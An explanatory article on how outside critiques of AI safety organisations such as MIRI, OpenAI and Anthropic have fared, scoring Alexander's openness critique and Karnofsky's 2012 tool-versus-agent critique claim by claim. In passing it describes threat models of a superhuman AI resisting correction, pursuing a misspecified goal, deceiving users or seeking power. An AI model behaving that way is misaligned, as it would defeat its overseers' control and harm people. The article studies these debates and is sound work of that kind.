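# The track record of outside critiques of AI safety organisations

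## The organisations, their critics and what counts as an outside critique

AI safety is the field that aims to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence. Three people founded its first organisation, a small nonprofit called the Singularity Institute, in 2000. The field now includes university groups, grantmakers and some of the most valuable companies in the world. For most of its history, people outside these organisations have criticised them in public. Some critics think the danger is imaginary, while others believe it is real but think the organisation they are criticising is wasting money on it or adding to it.

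### The danger the organisations exist to prevent

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarised the Singularity Institute's reasoning before explaining why it did not persuade him. In his summary, the institute argued that within 20 to 100 years someone may build a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. The machine would probably pursue a goal. Its intelligence would let it reshape the world to suit that goal, and people would be unable to stop it. Humans value only a tiny subset of the things a machine could aim at, so a goal chosen without great care would leave out something people need. The institute concluded that researchers must learn how to specify a safe goal before anyone builds the machine.

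In a standard illustration from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a factory AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible converts first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. The AI carries out its instructions exactly, but the instructions were bad. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, cited Bostrom in an early write-up of the subject. Its staff also gave a reason why ordinary trial and error might not catch such a mistake. Engineers can vouch for a bridge because they know its materials and the limited range of conditions it will face. Nobody knows how to vouch in the same way for a system that acts in all sorts of circumstances and may learn and change faster than its overseers can respond.

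The same write-up listed doubts. The timing was highly uncertain, progress might be slow (chess programs took decades to get from good amateur play to beating every human), and useful AI without goals of its own might come first. It also covered deliberate misuse, such as surveillance and cyberattacks, which the specialist organisations of the day had studied far less. This gap is relevant because much later criticism concerns which dangers these organisations choose to talk about.

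### From one nonprofit to the frontier labs

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. Its original mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2007 it moved towards reducing the risk from AI that other people might build. For years its staff mostly wrote, argued and helped run a conference, the Singularity Summit. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, was founded in 2005. The investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, were key early funders of this small field. In 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and turned to full-time technical research, chiefly "agent foundations", a mathematical programme on how an ideal reasoning agent should be designed.

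Large-scale philanthropy arrived through GiveWell, which in 2011 began working with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, to find where very large sums would do the most good. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the project was named Open Philanthropy in 2014, became independent of GiveWell in 2017 and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It made AI safety a focus area in 2016. By mid-2025 it had directed over $4 billion across all its causes, which range from farm animal welfare to pandemic preparedness. As a funder, it both judges other organisations and attracts criticism for its own choices.

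OpenAI, the first company-sized entrant, began as a nonprofit in December 2015. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release in which its founders promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 OpenAI said it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and set up a "capped-profit" company in which investors could earn a return up to a limit.

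A group of former OpenAI employees led by Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The founders argued that the most powerful models were coming anyway and that careful people should be among those building them. Companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs.

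Smaller research groups multiplied in the same years. Paul Christiano, who had also left OpenAI, started the Alignment Research Center in 2021. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs technical experiments on AI systems, seems to have begun in 2019 and grew quickly from 2021. The Center for AI Safety, founded in San Francisco in 2022, combines research with public advocacy. Conjecture, founded in London the same year, was set up as a for-profit company that planned to fund its safety research through investment and commercial products.

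After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the argument spread from specialists to the public. In 2023 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, governments set up institutes to test models, and OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were themselves saying that the most advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation.

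### What each kind of critic can do

Funders can put more direct pressure on an organisation than other critics can, because they control its money. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy's staff had strong reservations about MIRI's research and recommended a single grant of $500,000. MIRI raised $2,285,200 that year, according to its *2016 in review* (2017), so even the reduced grant was more than a fifth of its income. Open Philanthropy later aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget. An organisation that depends so heavily on one funder has to attend to that funder's objections whether or not they are right.

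Fellow researchers can't withhold grants, but they influence who joins an organisation and whose problems the field takes seriously. Open Philanthropy's staff believed that how MIRI communicated had made mainstream AI researchers dismissive of the whole subject, or afraid of being linked to it. That is a serious problem for a group with seven research fellows and assistant fellows.

Journalists can get answers from people who would rather not give them. In a story that ABC News ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press asked what the two companies stood to gain from their warnings, and pointed to the coming US elections and the companies' plans to sell shares. Spokespeople for both companies replied. The same story includes most of the other kinds of critic. Sarah Shoker, a fellow at a University of California, Berkeley security lab, objected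 that talk of human extinction pushes aside existing dangers, such as AI in weapons. Academics who hold this view control little that a frontier lab needs, and they exert influence through lawmakers and public opinion. People who want AI built faster are currently much closer to power. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". A critic in his position can help block the regulation that safety organisations ask for.

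Campaigners rely on mass support and publicity, using open letters, protests and pressure on politicians. An AI safety organisation can be a campaigner as well as a target, as when the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement against Anthropic in November 2026.

Former staff can describe what happened inside an organisation. Jacob Coxon, an engineer, left Anthropic in September 2026 with a post on X that called for a pause in development. The post drew a great deal of attention, and according to the Associated Press, the AI companies used it to advertise their own safety work when they needed new capital.

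### The change of scale

These instruments worked best on small organisations. The Singularity Institute's budget in 2009 was $541,080, and MIRI ran on about $2 million a year in 2016. By contrast, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion, breaking the $75 billion record that SpaceX had set in June.

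Anthropic's shares closed that day at $97.17, which made the company worth roughly $1.75 trillion according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Bhuiyan (2026) reported a valuation of $1.3 trillion at the same close in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*. At that price, the two valuations imply about 18 billion and 13 billion shares, so the reporters probably counted different classes of stock. The comparison with MIRI works with either valuation.

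Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. At that rate it takes in the equivalent of MIRI's entire 2016 budget in about half an hour. The company also showed a net loss of $80.7 billion, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, but this is mostly not a sign of financial weakness. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explained the loss as an accounting effect, because a rise in the share price forced the company to revalue notes it had issued to investors. By his count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the listing and still held $131 billion of it.

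Charitable funders have no financial leverage over a company with that much money. Critics of a frontier lab have to influence it through the other things it depends on: its staff, customers, reputation and the governments that regulate it.

### Where the line between inside and outside falls

An outside critique is a public, reasoned objection to an organisation by someone who neither works for it nor governs it at the time. This excludes private memos to management and bare insults such as "Doomer Industrial Complex", although a critic who uses that label may also have an argument with checkable grounds.

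Outside critics can be in contact with the organisations they assess and on good terms with them. Karnofsky showed a draft of his 2012 critique to the Singularity Institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, who conceded part of it before publication. MIRI's staff also read Open Philanthropy's 2016 assessment in advance. The field is small, and people move between judging organisations and running them. Four technical advisers helped Open Philanthropy judge MIRI's papers in 2016: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic, and Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, both of which outsiders now judge. The definition therefore depends on a person's position "at the time".

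Former employees are the first awkward case. Coxon became an outsider when he resigned, even though he had learned everything he knew about Anthropic while working there. Counting such people as outsiders seems right, because the organisation can no longer instruct or dismiss them. But it may still influence them through shares they own or a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids them to criticise it. Readers can therefore infer very little from a former employee's silence.

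A funder with a board seat is harder to classify. In 2017 Open Philanthropy made a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board, where he stayed until 2021. A funder without a seat can give or withhold money, but a director can also vote to replace the chief executive. Karnofsky's objections as a director therefore count as governance rather than outside critique, as does the board's attempt to remove Altman in 2023. A junior colleague at Open Philanthropy who criticised OpenAI in those years is also better treated as an insider, although the definition read literally would make that person an outsider, because Open Philanthropy's staff answered to one of OpenAI's directors.

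Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that generally elects a majority of the board. The trustees are insiders, although they are supposed to have no financial stake. People who buy ordinary shares are outsiders in practice, because the founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally.

### Why the field leans on its critics

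A firm that sells bad software learns this by losing customers. Charities rarely get such feedback, because donors pay for the work and somebody else receives it. Karnofsky counted the lack of helpful feedback among the main obstacles to an effective nonprofit. As early as 2010, in the comments under GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he argued that projects with tangible results in the short or medium term are "more prone to reality checks". AI safety work is an extreme case because it aims to prevent an event that has never happened, and a year without a catastrophe is consistent with the work succeeding, being useless or slowly making matters worse.

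Organisations can try to supply the missing test themselves. MIRI graded its own progress in five research areas each year and compared the grades with its earlier predictions. For 2016, it rated its progress "sizable" in one area and only "limited" in another, where it had predicted "modest" progress. This is more candid than most charities are, but MIRI both set the standard and judged whether it had met it.

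Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI's research shows how hard it is to assess such work from outside. The funder enlisted its four advisers and eight academics, and one of its officers spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda. The reviewers found relatively limited progress, but Open Philanthropy's staff were not confident that they fully understood the research. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not the progress was substantial.

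Frontier labs face a fierce market, but it doesn't test whether they can build AI safely. Anthropic's revenue is good evidence that customers find its models useful, but no evidence that the company could keep control of a much more capable model. Customers who pay for capability also reward a lab for building that model sooner.

Critics also lack quick feedback. Someone who calls a research programme worthless may wait decades to learn whether they were right, and usually knows less about the work than the people doing it. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 partly because its staff thought their own low opinion of MIRI's research might be mistaken.

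## How to judge whether a critique was right and whether it changed anything

A critique of an AI safety organisation usually mixes statements that anyone can check within a week with predictions that may take decades to test. A single verdict on the whole critique mostly reflects the part the judge remembers best. It is better to split the critique into claims and sort them by kind. For each claim, the judge writes down what would have counted as right or wrong on the day the critic made it, and only then looks at what happened and gives a verdict. The judge records the organisation's response separately, because organisations sometimes ignore correct criticism and act on mistaken criticism. Finally, the judge asks whether the organisation changed because of the critique or would have changed anyway.

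An early critique of OpenAI is a useful example because the founders' private reaction to it later became public. On 17 December 2015, six days after OpenAI announced its existence, Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* on the blog Slate Star Codex. OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, had told the journalist Steven Levy that they would give away their work so that no single company would control AI. Alexander thought this was dangerous. He imagined a careful developer, Dr. Good, who discovers how to build a very powerful AI but holds off while testing it. If Dr. Good has published everything, a careless rival, Dr. Amoral, can download the plans and switch the AI on first.

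### Splitting, sorting and testing the claims

Documents and witnesses can usually settle claims about what an organisation does, plans or spends. Claims about the world, such as how fast AI will improve, would be true or false even if the organisation did not exist. Claims about cause and effect predict that the organisation's conduct will make some outcome more likely. These are the hardest to check, because doing so requires estimating what would have happened if the organisation had behaved differently.

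Each claim gets one of four verdicts. A claim is *borne out* if events or documents match it as the critic worded it. It is *partly borne out* if they match the main point but the critic got something wrong that mattered to the argument. It is *not borne out* if it failed a fair test. It is *undecided* if it has not yet had a fair test, or if the public evidence cannot settle the result.

Alexander's post contains at least five claims that someone could check.

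| Claim | Kind | What would count as right | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI intends to give everyone whatever it develops | Organisation | The founders' plans in 2015 match the claim | Partly borne out |
| Once researchers have the basic principles, extra computing power will do most of the rest | World | Larger versions of known designs keep improving | Partly borne out |
| AI may go from far below human ability to far above it within weeks | World | A jump of that size and speed | Undecided |
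| An AI more powerful than people may resist correction | World | An AI of that kind does so | Undecided |
| Publishing everything lets the most careless developer set the pace | Cause and effect | A careless developer uses published work to do what it otherwise could not | Undecided |

We give no separate verdict on his conclusion that the benefits of openness did not justify the risk. That conclusion depends on how he weighed the other claims against each other, and two people who agreed on every fact could weigh them differently.

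Alexander's evidence for OpenAI's intentions was Altman's statement to Levy that "any of the work that we do will be available to everyone". But nine days before the post appeared, the founders had filed a certificate of incorporation, included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), in which they promised only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Alexander reported the public position correctly, but the founders had left themselves room to depart from it.

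Alexander's guess about computing power was a good one. He supposed researchers might need only a few basic principles, enough for an AI as clever as a cow, and could then reach human level by simulating more neurons. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk that the simplest ideas about neural networks had been right but had needed modern hardware to work. OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. But Sutskever also thought several key ideas were still missing. OpenAI also found that it needed billions of dollars, whereas Alexander had pictured adding a line to the code.

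The claims about a sudden jump and about resistance to correction both concern machines whose general abilities far exceed people's, and no lab is known to have built one. Since 2015, AI has advanced over years rather than weeks. This is some evidence against a sudden jump, but one could still happen.

Bill Hibbard, who was petitioning for open AI research, objected to the claim about careless developers in March 2016. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he argued that the first human-level AI will need large-scale computing resources. If so, few careless people could run it, whatever they downloaded. OpenAI's later discovery of how much hardware it needed supports Hibbard's argument, but some careless developers could still be rich enough to afford the hardware.

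A partial test came in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model that reportedly performs about as well as leading American ones. Dellinger (2026) reported in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the open approach a risk that makes AI "ungovernable", but added that he might accept the extra risk from models at this level. Strong open models now exist without the catastrophe that Alexander described, but he was writing about superhuman machines, which Kimi K3 is not.

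### What OpenAI did about it

The response scale also has four values. An organisation *changed strategy* if it altered its main aim or its general approach to that aim. It *changed a practice* if it altered a particular rule, contract or procedure. If it changed neither, it either *answered in words only* or *did not answer*. The scale does not cover why an organisation acted, so a change can be recorded before anyone knows its cause.

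On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a rocket. He also linked to Alexander's post, warned that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Early public copies of the email hid the sender's name, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduced a version from court records that includes it.

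Musk forwarded the message six minutes later to Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that Sutskever answered within the hour. He fairly summarised the argument that if AI improves very suddenly, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything helps an unscrupulous builder who has enough hardware. He did not dispute it. As AI drew closer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open", and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

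At that point OpenAI had answered in words only, and in private. The public did not see the reply for eight years.

OpenAI did then become much less open. In its 2018 charter, it still promised to publish most of its research but expected that safety and security concerns would "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". In 2019 it at first held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that generates text. In 2022 it removed the words about open source from its certificate of incorporation. The 98-page paper released with GPT-4 in March 2023 disclosed nothing about the contents of the training data, as a critic quoted by Fortune (2023) complained. It also left out the model's size and training method. OpenAI had once promised to make all its work available, so withholding the main facts about its most important product was a change of strategy.

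### Whether the post caused the change

Judging whether a critique caused a change starts with whether the organisation read it. OpenAI's leaders clearly did, but the evidence for most critiques is much weaker.

It also matters whether the organisation credited the critique. Sutskever discussed "the article" but never wrote that it had changed his mind, and his answer reads as though he already held the view or found it obvious. OpenAI published the reply only in March 2024, after Musk had sued it for abandoning its founding mission. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) used the exchange to argue that Musk had always known that the mission did not require giving away the most powerful AI. An organisation's account of its own motives is evidence, but the organisation chooses what to include. The passage quoted in the post's main text stops just before the remark about recruitment, the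 part that makes OpenAI's early openness look least principled.

The timing fits in one respect. The *OpenAI Email Archives* also include an answer that Brockman drafted for a *Wired* fact-checker in March 2016. He wrote that giving away research was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. OpenAI's conduct changed much more slowly. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a later critique that cites Alexander, still faulted OpenAI for sharing results that would help less careful groups to compete. GPT-4 came seven years after the emails. Sutskever had tied secrecy to the approach of powerful AI, so a delay is consistent with his answer, but many other things could have caused the change in that time.

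The best evidence against the post's influence is that the founders had discussed limits on openness before Alexander wrote it. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk an ongoing conversation about which work to open-source. On 20 November he wrote that the organisation's bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". A month later, Alexander hoped that OpenAI would have "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly", which was very close to what Altman had already planned.

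The founders do not seem to have carried out that plan. The bylaws that took effect on 4 January 2016, two days after the exchange with Hassabis, contain no such clause. Altman had also meant to mention it in researchers' employment contracts, and perhaps he did. But if the post had alarmed the founders, they had an obvious chance to respond in the bylaws that week.

Competition was one of several other pressures that pushed the same way. In March 2023 Sutskever told Fortune that the secrecy around GPT-4 was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". This is strong evidence because he also wrote the 2016 reply. He emphasised a different reason to The Verge. The blog post *Incoming hot take on this Verge article* quotes him as saying "Flat out, we were wrong". He reasoned that open-sourcing makes no sense if AI is going to become extremely powerful. That is close to Alexander's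 argument, although Sutskever now called the early openness a mistake, whereas in 2016 he had defended it as a temporary recruiting tool.

Competition also came up when Musk's lawsuit reached trial in 2026. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom, OpenAI's lawyer said the company changed the certificate in 2022 to avoid speeding up competitors. An email that Altman sent to the board in October 2022 is more revealing, because in it he treated openness as a way to compete. He proposed releasing a small language model that people could run on their own computers, which he thought would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to get funding.

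Even so, a wish not to help competitors can come from concern about safety. Nick Bostrom argued in a 2016 paper, whose abstract is quoted in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016), that openness about source code and science could make the race to build advanced AI so close that the winner has no time for safety measures. The lawyer's explanation fits either motive, because someone who accepted Bostrom's argument would keep secrets from rivals, and so would someone who only wanted to beat them. Bostrom's paper also shows that Alexander was not the only person making this case. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, described a year of discussion about openness in which Alexander's post was one of several contributions.

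The other rival explanation for OpenAI's growing secrecy is money. OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 how much computing power would cost. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* recounts that investors in the capped-profit company of 2019 could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and that Microsoft initially invested $1 billion. Investors who expect a return have good reason to want a company not to give away what it sells. OpenAI took its largest steps towards secrecy in 2022 and 2023, after it had such investors.

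On this evidence, the post was probably not the main cause of OpenAI's turn to secrecy. Competition, money and an earlier plan would have been enough without it. Its most likely effect was to lead Sutskever to write down, 16 days later, a policy that OpenAI's leaders were already inclined to adopt. An internal document from 2018 to 2022 showing that someone used Alexander's argument to decide what to publish would be a good reason to revise this judgement.

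A court judgment is good evidence only on the questions the court answered. In May 2026, the jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI decided that he had sued too late. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its original commitments (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

### How scoring goes wrong

Hindsight is the most common source of error. Sutskever's January 2016 email was a quick reply about a distant future, but readers who know how secretive OpenAI became are likely to see it as the moment of decision. Hindsight can also be unfair to critics. Alexander could not have read Altman's private emails, so he was not careless to take the founders at their word. A claim can be reasonable given what people could have checked at the time and still turn out to be partly wrong, so whether it was reasonable and whether it was true should be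 judged separately.

People also remember famous critiques and forget the rest. Suppose 40 critics each make one prediction with a one-in-ten chance of coming true by luck. About four will come true. If people still quote only those four, critics as a group will seem almost always right. Similarly, outsiders only know that Alexander's post reached OpenAI's founders because Musk fell out with them and the emails became public. Other critiques may have had more influence without leaving a public record. The best protection is to choose which critiques to examine before looking up how they turned out.

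Some claims are too vague to be proved wrong. Hassabis told Musk that OpenAI's approach "may increase the risk to the world". That could well be true, but no event would refute it, because the world could survive and still have been at greater risk. Alexander's claim about a sudden jump has the same weakness, since he wrote only that it might happen, without giving a probability or date. A judge can sometimes make such a claim testable by asking what the critic would have accepted as evidence against it. If there is no answer, the claim should not count in the critic's favour when something bad happens.

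The last difficulty is judging warnings that worked. If a critic warns that a policy will cause a disaster and the organisation drops the policy, the disaster may never come, and the critic will look like an alarmist. The right verdict is usually undecided, because the prediction was never tested. But anyone whose predicted disaster didn't happen can say the warning prevented it, so the claim needs evidence. The critic's side should be able to show that the organisation changed course, and preferably that others who kept the policy came to harm. OpenAI's case allows a rough comparison, because other developers went on releasing strong open models, and so far this has not led to the outcome Alexander feared.

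### Why the way of counting matters

The success rate calculated from a set of verdicts depends heavily on the method. Suppose one critique makes eight claims, six of them right, and another makes two, both wrong. Counting claims gives six right out of ten, or 60%. Scoring each critique separately gives 75% and 0%, for an average of 37.5%.

Counting by claim gives long critiques more weight and rewards critics for padding their arguments with safe statements, while counting by critique gives a two-line complaint as much weight as a detailed investigation. Claims in the same piece also tend to be right or wrong together. For example, much of Alexander's case against openness is weaker if AI cannot improve suddenly.

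A critic's score also depends on how the judge counts partial and undecided verdicts. Of Alexander's five claims, two are partly borne out and three are undecided. A hostile judge could score him at 0%, because none is fully borne out. A judge who accepts partial success could give him two out of five, or 40%, and one who also leaves out the undecided claims could give him two out of two, or 100%. The full tally is much harder to misuse than any of these percentages, though it is less memorable.

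## The 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, claim by claim

Holden Karnofsky's 2012 critique is the best-documented case in the field because the Singularity Institute answered his objections in public within weeks, and four years later he published an account of which ones he no longer believed. OpenAI's founders discussed Alexander's objections in private emails.

GiveWell's supporters had repeatedly asked it to evaluate the institute. When a commenter on GiveWell's 2010 post objected that AI safety did not suit its standard methods, Karnofsky agreed and said he hoped to widen them. GiveWell did so in September 2011 by announcing a programme open to any kind of charity. The following May, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell still did not plan to recommend the institute. He thought donors would probably help the institute's mission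 more by withholding money than by giving it.

Karnofsky hoped that someone would change his mind, that the institute would fix its faults, or that it would lose support to better projects. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies and listed achievements and endorsements that might persuade him. His critique is easier to judge than most because he said in advance what would count against it.

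### The danger of a friendly maximiser

The institute wanted a theory of "Friendliness", a way to give a superhuman AI a goal that suits people. Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that it succeeded. In his scenario, the institute writes an argument that the AI's goal is safe and believes the argument is airtight, 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check it, and somebody switches the AI on. He put the chance of disaster in that case at more than 90%.

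Karnofsky admitted he had no tight argument for this. He quoted a comparison with cryptography by Wei Dai, a contributor to the forum LessWrong. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers sometimes prove that a system is secure and then discover that the proof was wrong or that they had defined "secure" badly. Karnofsky added that an AI with a safe goal might have a flawed picture of the world, and that the flaw might not show until the AI had already made large changes. He most distrusted complicated plans that nobody could test first.

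Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied in June in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012). He agreed that the problem was hard but asked how Karnofsky could know that such a careful team would fail. He argued that human wishes are complicated, but not infinitely so. He also thought Karnofsky might have misunderstood the purpose of the proof, which was to show that an AI would keep its goal while rewriting its own code. Most of the safety, he argued, would have to come from choosing the right thing to prove.

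Nobody has launched an AI of this kind, so the claim is undecided. Neither man had a good way to estimate the probability, and the 90% figure mostly reflects how strongly Karnofsky doubted the plan. He was more pessimistic on this point than the institute was.

### Tools and agents

Karnofsky modelled his alternative on Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide. He described a "tool" and an "agent" as programs that both start by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a set of data D. A tool then explains A and its likely effects to a person, whereas an agent carries out A. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the code that acts.

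Karnofsky thought that nearly all software allowed this, so a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". He used AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. A tool would have no goals of its own and so no reason to deceive its users, who could use it to study how to build a safe agent. He complained that the institute had published practically nothing on why an AGI would have to be an agent. He concluded that the institute's work would probably have no effect, but that any effect it did have would make human extinction more likely.

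Karnofsky had heard the objection that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone that reckless would not slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness either, and that the remedy would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

Yudkowsky replied that a machine that only makes suggestions is easy to describe in English but much harder to specify in mathematics. In a 2011 conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, Karnofsky had sketched such a tool as a short program that scores every possible action (GiveWell, 2011). Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps does not check every route. Mathematicians and programmers needed about 30 years to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. He argued that a machine that plans better than people would have to do original research like this and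 write new code.

People might also be unable to check the machine's answers. If it recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, they might have no way to confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. Yudkowsky also adapted a LessWrong commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide in despair. This eliminates the disease at no cost, even though the machine only displayed text.

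Karnofsky responded by proposing a procedure based on AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. A program would compute the best plan, print it and answer questions about its effects, but would contain no code for carrying it out. People would adjust the program's goal until the plan looked safe, then carry out the plan by other means. They would allow more automation only after many good results. He argued that this would let developers learn from experiments, unlike a theory finished in advance.

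Yudkowsky's main objection was that AIXI ranks plans by the sense data it will receive, such as a reward signal, and nobody knew how to give it a goal in the outside world. The problem arises even in the Game of Life, a simulated grid in which small patterns called gliders move about. Nobody could specify an AI that would try to make gliders regardless of how it represented the grid. The printed plan would therefore aim to produce certain inputs, which might have little to do with what the user wanted.

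Yudkowsky made a good case that a powerful tool would be harder to specify than Karnofsky had suggested, but he did not show that it would be as dangerous as an agent. Much of the dispute depends on what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely what that is.

The charge of neglect is easier to settle, because Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, conceded that it had not dealt with tool AI clearly in writing. Karnofsky's claim therefore holds up. Yudkowsky argued that this was not negligence, because every critic had a different "obvious" solution. The AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, for example, had not proposed tools.

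### A chain of assumptions

Karnofsky also thought the institute's scenario depended on too many specific developments. AI would have to jump to general intelligence, even though specialised programs were overtaking people in one area after another. Those programs would also have to leave the world similar enough for earlier safety theory to still be useful. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He thought there was over a 90% chance that the institute's distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

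He suggested that friendliness might come as part of ordinary software development, since programmers judged an assistant such as Siri by how much it helped people. Muehlhauser answered that there was reason for concern even without a sudden jump, because machines would eventually do most tasks and would not necessarily do what people like.

West (2023), in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, asked readers how the debate had turned out. On LessWrong, one participant recalled a story that MIRI's Nate Soares had used to explain the danger, in which a magic broom told to fill a cauldron floods the room because adding more water makes it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. The participant observed that ChatGPT usually interprets requests with common sense rather than so literally. Its developers trained it on human writing and then on examples of good answers,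 without ever writing a goal for it by hand.

This supports Karnofsky's suspicion that the details would be different. But the participant also thought that worries about deception and power-seeking remained valid, and the field's central question is still whether an AI's aims suit people. By 2015 Karnofsky considered a mismatch in aims a real risk. His claim is partly borne out. He was right to doubt the specifics, but the underlying problem has not so far become irrelevant, as he had expected it would.

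### The objections to the organisation

In the second half of his critique, Karnofsky questioned the institute's competence. He argued that it had produced an enormous amount of argument without clearly answering his objections, and that it had few impressive endorsements. Supporters pointed him to Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but after watching both men speak, he suspected they disagreed with the institute. He also argued that it had passed up chances to test itself, and that goals such as "publish more papers" were too vague to measure it by.

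The institute's staff and supporters also seemed to believe that they reasoned better than other people. Karnofsky had read and enjoyed most of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, but he compared them to good essays about basketball, which don't show that the writer can play. He wanted to see successful businesses, prestigious awards or clear innovations as evidence. The core staff seemed to spend more time on forum posts and rationality training than on AI or the theory of Friendliness.

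Karnofsky's last complaint was about the theft of $118,803 from the institute in 2009, about 22% of that year's $541,080 budget. He considered this a major failure of hiring or financial controls, and he had not seen a satisfactory public explanation.

After reading a draft, Muehlhauser wrote that he generally found the complaints either correct, especially about "past organizational competence", or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. In a comment under the post, he listed what had changed since September 2011. Before then, the institute had no strategic plan and no working donor database, and it ignored its accountant's recommendations. By May 2012 it had a plan, a database, monthly progress reports and a plain-language introduction to AI risk, and three or four people regularly checked its bank accounts. He reported that the institute had won court judgments for much of the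 stolen money, though he dated the theft to 2010. He said these changes had brought the institute, then in its twelfth year, to a "basic" level of organisational function.

These admissions confirm Karnofsky's criticisms of the institute's poor explanations, weak financial controls and lack of evidence for superior rationality. On the last point, Muehlhauser blamed many of the delays on "a gap in general rationality". The admissions only partly confirm the complaint about activities. Karnofsky described them correctly, but Muehlhauser argued that the institute had to attract donors and talented people before it could form a research team, so the activities may have served its goals indirectly.

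### Who deserves credit for the reforms

Some of the institute's reforms came before Karnofsky's post, so the post cannot have caused them. The institute hired Muehlhauser in September 2011, and he became executive director that November. Amy Willey, hired in December 2009, had already introduced monthly board meetings and financial reports. Crowley (2012) reposted the organisational objections for separate discussion in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*. A commenter there said Muehlhauser had "already agreed with most of the stuff" before Karnofsky wrote it.

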